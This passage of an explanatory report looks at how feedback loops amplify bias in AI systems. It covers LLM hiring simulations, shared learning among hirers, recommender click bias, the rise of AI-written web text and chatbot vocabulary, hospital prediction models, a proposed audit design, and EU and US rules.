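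The same group usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next, which suggests that the models were not just reacting to the sound of the names. On a scale where 0 means identical results in every game, the models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, so some of its very strong sorting may have come from a fixed preference rather than from experience within the game.

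A simple example shows how luck can have this effect. Suppose a hirer starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely for each group, so each group's expected rate is 50%, and always picks the group with the highest expected rate. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, the estimate for Tufas rises to 67%. The others stay at 50%, so the next doctor is also a Tufa. The hirer will try another group only if Tufa failures outnumber Tufa successes. If the Tufas' true success rate is 90%, the chance of that ever happening is one in nine. Whichever group is chosen first for a type of job will therefore usually keep it.

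Nothing in the hirer's record indicates a problem. Tufa doctors do succeed 90% of the time, and the other groups would have done equally well, so the hirer loses no points by ignoring them. If another group were better, the hirer would lose points by ignoring it but still wouldn't know.

### Why a bonus for variety worked

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the sorting.

| Change | Result |
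|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Slightly less sorting in most models, often not a reliable difference |
| Raising the temperature to 1.5 | No reliable change in three of four models; Qwen 2.5-72B fell to 0.91 |
| Cutting every success rate to 10% | Less sorting, but Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 when answering directly, against 0.31 with step-by-step reasoning |
| Using success rates that GPT-4o considered realistic (6–87%) | GPT-4o scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 with reasoning |
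| Showing candidates' age and education, in a similar task about resettling refugees | Index fell by 0.70 on average |
| Showing hair colour and tattoo shape instead | Index fell by 0.42 on average |
| Asking for fairness, or describing fairness or diversity as a value | Sometimes less sorting, but much less effective than a bonus |
| Paying a bonus for variety | Almost all models scored below random assignment; Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted |

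The simple hirer's behavior explains the effect of low success rates. When 90% of hires fail, its first choice for a job usually fails at once, and it moves on to another group. Changing the temperature probably had little effect because the models were nearly certain of their choices. If a model gives one group a probability of 99% and splits the rest equally, a temperature of 1.5 lowers that figure only to 94%.

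The bonus changed which choice paid best. For each hire, the model earned an extra

1 / (1 + number of people it had already hired from that group for that type of job)

After a model has hired five Tufa doctors, hiring a sixth would earn an expected 0.9 points for success plus a bonus of 0.17, or 1.07 in total. Hiring a first Weki doctor would earn a bonus of 1. Even if the model estimated only a 50% chance that the Weki doctor would succeed, the expected total would be 1.5 points, so it would hire the Weki doctor and gain evidence about a group it had not hired from. An instruction to be fair does not change the points, and a model can easily treat hiring from the group with the best record as fair.

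However, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of learning, because the bonus rewards almost exactly what the index measures. A model could earn it by rotating through the groups without learning anything about them. Wu and colleagues also warn that if success rates differ between groups, for instance because of education, rewarding diversity can reduce the number of successful hires. An employer worried about this could instead reward information, with a bonus that is largest for the groups it knows least about and shrinks as it gathers evidence.

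### When hirers share their results

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, found that pooling experience can worsen the problem of too little evidence, even though it seems a natural remedy. They had teams of ten managers hire repeatedly from ten groups. In some teams each manager saw only their own results, and in others all managers saw the whole team's results.

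The managers in the first experiment were simulated learners that updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule and chose which group to hire from by Thompson sampling, a method with built-in exploration. For each group, the learner draws a random success rate from its current beliefs, then hires from the group with the highest draw. GPT-4o played the managers in the second experiment, and 2,000 people recruited online played them in the third.

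| Managers | Rounds | Extra successes from sharing, when one group was best | Concentration with sharing, when all groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups got over half of all hires, and some got under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | About 80% of hires came from one group |
| People | 50 | 17% | One group got over half of final-round hires in more than 78% of trials |

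When the groups differed, sharing let the Bayesian learners identify the best group about 170 rounds earlier. When all groups were equal, sharing made hiring far less equal and produced no extra successes for the Bayesian learners. Without sharing, each group received roughly 10% of the Bayesian learners' hires and 5–15% of GPT-4o's.

Managers who work alone can also come to favour one group, but ten managers with separate luck will tend to favour different groups, so their preferences roughly balance out across the market. Managers who share results all respond to the same luck and tend to favour the same group. They also gather evidence ten times as fast, so they become confident and stop exploring after fewer rounds. One participant described watching which group the others were choosing and following their lead.

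Gao and Bai reduced the concentration, but did not eliminate it, by making the learners explore more or giving them optimistic initial beliefs. A manager who expects every untried group to do very well will try another group after only a few disappointments. A later version of the work, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

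These experiments tested only complete sharing and no sharing, and the managers knew only each candidate's group. But a similar effect could arise if many employers used a single hiring system that learned from all their results. Chance results early on would then affect hiring at every employer, and recruiters who followed the system's recommendations, as Wilson and colleagues' participants did, would be unlikely to hire from the groups it had too little evidence about.

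### Clicks on what was shown

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products that a user sees, can make both mistakes. Suppose that listeners click on each of two equally good songs 20% of the times they see it. A platform happens to show one song 600 times and the other 400 times, so they get 120 and 80 clicks. If the platform promotes songs by their number of clicks, the first song gets more exposure and its lead grows, like district B's. Dividing clicks by showings reveals that the songs are equally popular.

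Position on the page has a similar effect. If 80% of users look at the top item and 40% look at the second, the top item will get twice as many clicks even if both are equally appealing. A developer can correct for this by weighting each click in inverse proportion to the chance that the user saw the item. This correction is unreliable for items that hardly anyone sees. If one user in 1,000 sees a song, each click on it counts as 1,000, so a single accidental click can make the song look popular.

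Showing some items at random supplies the missing evidence, but slowly. A platform with 1,000 songs might reserve 5% of its 100,000 daily showings for random choices, which would give each song about five extra showings a day. Estimating a click rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points takes about 400 showings, or 80 days, and by then the song may be out of fashion.

A correction that works at first can fail later, as happened in simulations of many retraining rounds mentioned by Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. It is therefore important to test corrections over many rounds, but few researchers have done so. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction while the system kept learning from its own results, and all but two of those concerned recommender systems. They also cite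 a survey of research on popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend items that are already popular, in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model.

Most of the 24 studies changed how the model learns. Five reweighted the data during training, and six changed the model's objective, in some cases to reward exploration. Others adjusted the finished recommendations, for example by re-ranking them. The review classifies these methods but does not rank them, and a ranking would mean little because the studies used such different simulators and measures.

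Thirteen of the studies measured only performance, such as the share of recommendations that users clicked on. Four measured only fairness, such as how evenly exposure was spread among items, and seven measured both. Fairness is especially neglected in tests on real users, since only three of the ten studies that included such tests measured it at all. Industry researchers took part in 17 of the 24 studies, and a company has an obvious interest in whether a correction reduces clicks. But clicks alone can't show whether the correction reduced the slant. More exposure for a popular item isn't always a slant, because some items are popular because they are good, and a platform can find out which ones only by also showing their competitors.

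## Evidence and legal duties for systems in use

Most of the loops described so far ran in laboratories or simulations. To show that a slant had grown through a loop in a system that people really use, a researcher would have to establish four things:

1. One version of the system had a measurable slant.
2. Its outputs moved people's answers or the records towards that slant, compared with similar people or records that it didn't reach.
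3. The developer trained the next version on those answers or records.
4. The next version was more slanted than it would have been without them.

No published study appears to have done all four for one system. The policing studies did not follow the software's later predictions, and OpenAI did not show that GPT-4o had changed its users. Researchers have learned more about separate parts of the loop, especially on the web, where text from chatbots can become training data for later ones.

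### How much of the web is machine-written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived pages from the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran each page's longest paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial AI detector. By mid-2025 the detector classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

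In the researchers' own tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they tried only 20 AI-written and 20 human-written texts at each length. The detector also flagged almost nothing written before ChatGPT, which is better evidence that it rarely flags human writing but doesn't show how much AI writing it misses.

Two later studies analysed old and new pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages. They corrected their results for the detectors' false alarms, which they estimated partly from pages archived before 2022, and for missed AI text, which they estimated from texts of known origin. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed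 490,000 English pages for the Pew Research Center and reported the share that the detector flagged.

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share written or edited with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
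| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |

The 33% and the 10% are hard to reconcile, since both teams used the same archive and the same open version of the Pangram detector. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share w of human pages and catches a share c of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is

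(f − w) / (c − w)

Pew Research Center found that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so w is about 0.01. The detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages for a flagged share of 10% to mean a true share of 33%. Part of the gap must come from the teams counting different pages. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left 58% of the archive. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, their English figure would fall to about 19% of all pages, still almost twice Pew's.

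The evidence is clearer about how AI's share of the web is changing than about how large it is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

The AI-written pages in Dolezal and colleagues' sample were also more positive in tone, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. A training set in which 35% of pages were AI-written would average 0.47. Some of this difference may come from what people use AI to write, since advertisements, for example, are positive whoever writes them. The researchers found no reliable link between the amount of AI text and factual errors.

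The share of AI text in training data can differ from its share of the web, though, because developers filter web pages and favour some sources. According to Visokay and colleagues, 11.6% of pages on the most widely linked domains contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. The share on US government domains was 5.8%. A developer who prefers well-known sites will therefore collect a much smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole contains.

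### Chatbot words in human writing and speech

Early chatbots used some words far more often than people did, so a rise in those words can help show how widely writers use chatbots. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its use in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. From the excess of such words, they calculated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

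New research topics can also change vocabulary. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) controls for this by comparing older papers with AI paraphrases of the same texts and attributes the change in style to language models.

These counts can't show whether a chatbot wrote a given "delves" or a person picked up the word from a chatbot. Either way, the word may end up in later training data. But if people have adopted it, a developer can't remove it by filtering out machine-written text.

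Unscripted speech is a better test of adoption. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared about 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words that chatbots use unusually often became about 23% more common on average, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" showed no reliable rise. "Align" did, but perhaps because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and the study had no comparison group unexposed to ChatGPT.

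Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used other words as a comparison group. The current version of the study, which includes recordings up to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that software classified as spontaneous conversation. For "delve", they combined words that ChatGPT uses neither unusually often nor unusually rarely into a mixture that had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than predicted from the mixture (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%).

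Of the 36 word stems that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in podcasts after its release, 13 of them reliably. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found no such rise, which counts against a trend already under way. The podcasts can't show whether speakers got the words from chatbots, from articles written with chatbots or from each other.

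An experiment with 496 people showed that direct contact with a chatbot is enough to influence people's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment lasted one session, so it can't show whether the habit lasted the rest of the day.

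The fashion for "delve" had faded by early 2026, when the word was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than predicted. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found a similar reversal in 1.25 million journal articles. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Of the 80 terms they tracked, 30 became less common in 2025, though "underscores" kept rising, from 15.6% to 22.8%.

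Yakura and colleagues suggest that "delve" declined because people began to avoid a word that had become a sign of AI writing and because OpenAI's newer models used it less. This may be the closest outsiders have come to observing a full feedback loop, and the bias faded. But OpenAI may have suppressed the word deliberately, so its decline doesn't show what retraining models on people's altered language would have done.

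### Predictions that change hospital records

In a hospital, a prediction can change a patient's treatment within hours, and the result goes into the records that a later model may learn from. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

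Retraining on such records can undo the benefit. Suppose that 40% of patients of a certain type would develop low blood pressure without early treatment, and 10% would with it. Suppose also that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more. The first model correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat these patients early and the new records show a rate of 10%. A second model trained only on those records predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating these patients early and the rate returns to 40%.

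Keeping the old records only delays this. If each batch of records is the same size, the average rate falls to 25% after one batch of treated patients, 20% after two and 17.5% after three, when treatment stops. The model needs data on who received treatment so that it can predict outcomes without treatment.

In *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues drew attention to feedback loops in which models get worse because their predictions affect future data. They returned to the problem in *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022).

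A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models that stay accurate in use while harming patients. For example, a model might give one type of patient a 30% chance of surviving with intensive treatment and another type 80%. If doctors stop offering the treatment to the first type and only 10% of them survive, the model will separate survivors from non-survivors better than before. Conversely, a model that seems to get worse at telling patients apart may be helping the ones it flags.

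Evidence from hospitals is much thinner than the theory. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described such loops as "not yet observed in healthcare", and it is still hard to find a documented case of a hospital model whose bias grew through retraining. One reason may be that many hospitals rarely retrain their models, which gives errors little chance to build up from one version to the next, though the models can still mislead doctors. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, suggests that models in clinical use often lack a plan for updating.

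### Why outsiders can't attribute a change to the loop

The web no longer has a comparison group unaffected by AI. AI text appears even on the most widely linked domains, and people who never use a chatbot still read and hear the words of those who do. Text from before ChatGPT is free of its influence but out of date.

Society changes at the same time. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, words about COVID-19 surged and then declined, and "prompt" became more common as people talked about using chatbots. A change in a model's opinions could likewise follow a real change in public opinion.

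Developers may also remove AI-written pages from the next model's training data, add older text or train a habit out of the model, and they seldom publish the details. An outsider who doesn't know when a company retrained a model, and on what data, can't tell whether people's behaviour shifted before or after the model's. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, Lauren Treiman of Washington University in St. Louis argues that people must be told how algorithms were created and what biases those algorithms have.

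### An audit that could detect a loop

The organisation that runs a system can avoid many of these problems, because it controls the records and the retraining. A workable audit would have four parts:

- **A fixed test set.** Every version answers the same cases, which the developer never uses for training.
- **A log of influence.** Each new record shows which version was in use, what it recommended, whether the person deciding saw the recommendation, and what happened next.
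- **A reserve of fresh data.** For a random share of cases, people decide without seeing the system's output. In medicine this is acceptable only where ordinary care without the model is safe.
- **A comparison copy.** At every retraining, the developer also trains a copy without the records that the system influenced, and measures the slant of both.

The fixed test set makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an auditor wants to measure a change in the share of favourable answers to within 1 percentage point, and the share is near 50%. With a new random sample for each version, the auditor needs about 19,200 cases per version. If both versions answer the same cases and differ on only 5% of them, about 1,900 cases are enough.

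The comparison copy separates the loop's effect from other effects. The table adds such a copy to the earlier example, in which half the data is fresh, the fresh data has a 3-point slant and the loop has a gain of 1.5.

| Version | Slant in its training data | Slant in its outputs | Slant of a copy trained only on fresh data | Added by the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
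| 3 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 6.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If people's own judgements became more slanted, the outputs of both the real model and its copy would shift, and only the gap between them would be due to the loop. The copy has to train on as many records as the real model, because the amount of data can also affect the slant.

Tests of general quality are not enough, because they can miss a growing slant, as they did in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. The auditor should compare each version with the first one as well as the previous one, since a slant that grows by half a point per version would go unnoticed if each version were compared only with the one before. The log should record whether each version started from the previous one's weights, because traits grew much more reliably under that condition in Roe and colleagues' preference training.

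The reserve is the hardest part to keep unbiased. People who now decide without the system may have picked up its bias when they used it earlier, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, so the most useful reserve includes some people who have never used it. People can also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which people divided money with a partner. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when this cost them money, and they kept doing so after the training ended.

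### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must build these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. They must also ensure that any such loops are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures".

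High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, some police work and examining visa applications. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so the article doesn't cover most interactions between chatbots and the web. It also doesn't limit how much a slant may grow or prescribe a test such as a comparison copy.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers a system that stays fixed in use but whose developer replaces it every year with a retrained version. Article 10 helps fill this gap by requiring developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, but it does not specifically require them to mark which later training records they influenced.

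These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Some US rules are partly relevant to feedback loops but not aimed at them. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices seek advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, including retraining. The maker has to describe the changes, their risks and how it will test them. New York City prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes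 and races, but doesn't have to check whether the tool's earlier choices shaped the data behind its later ones.
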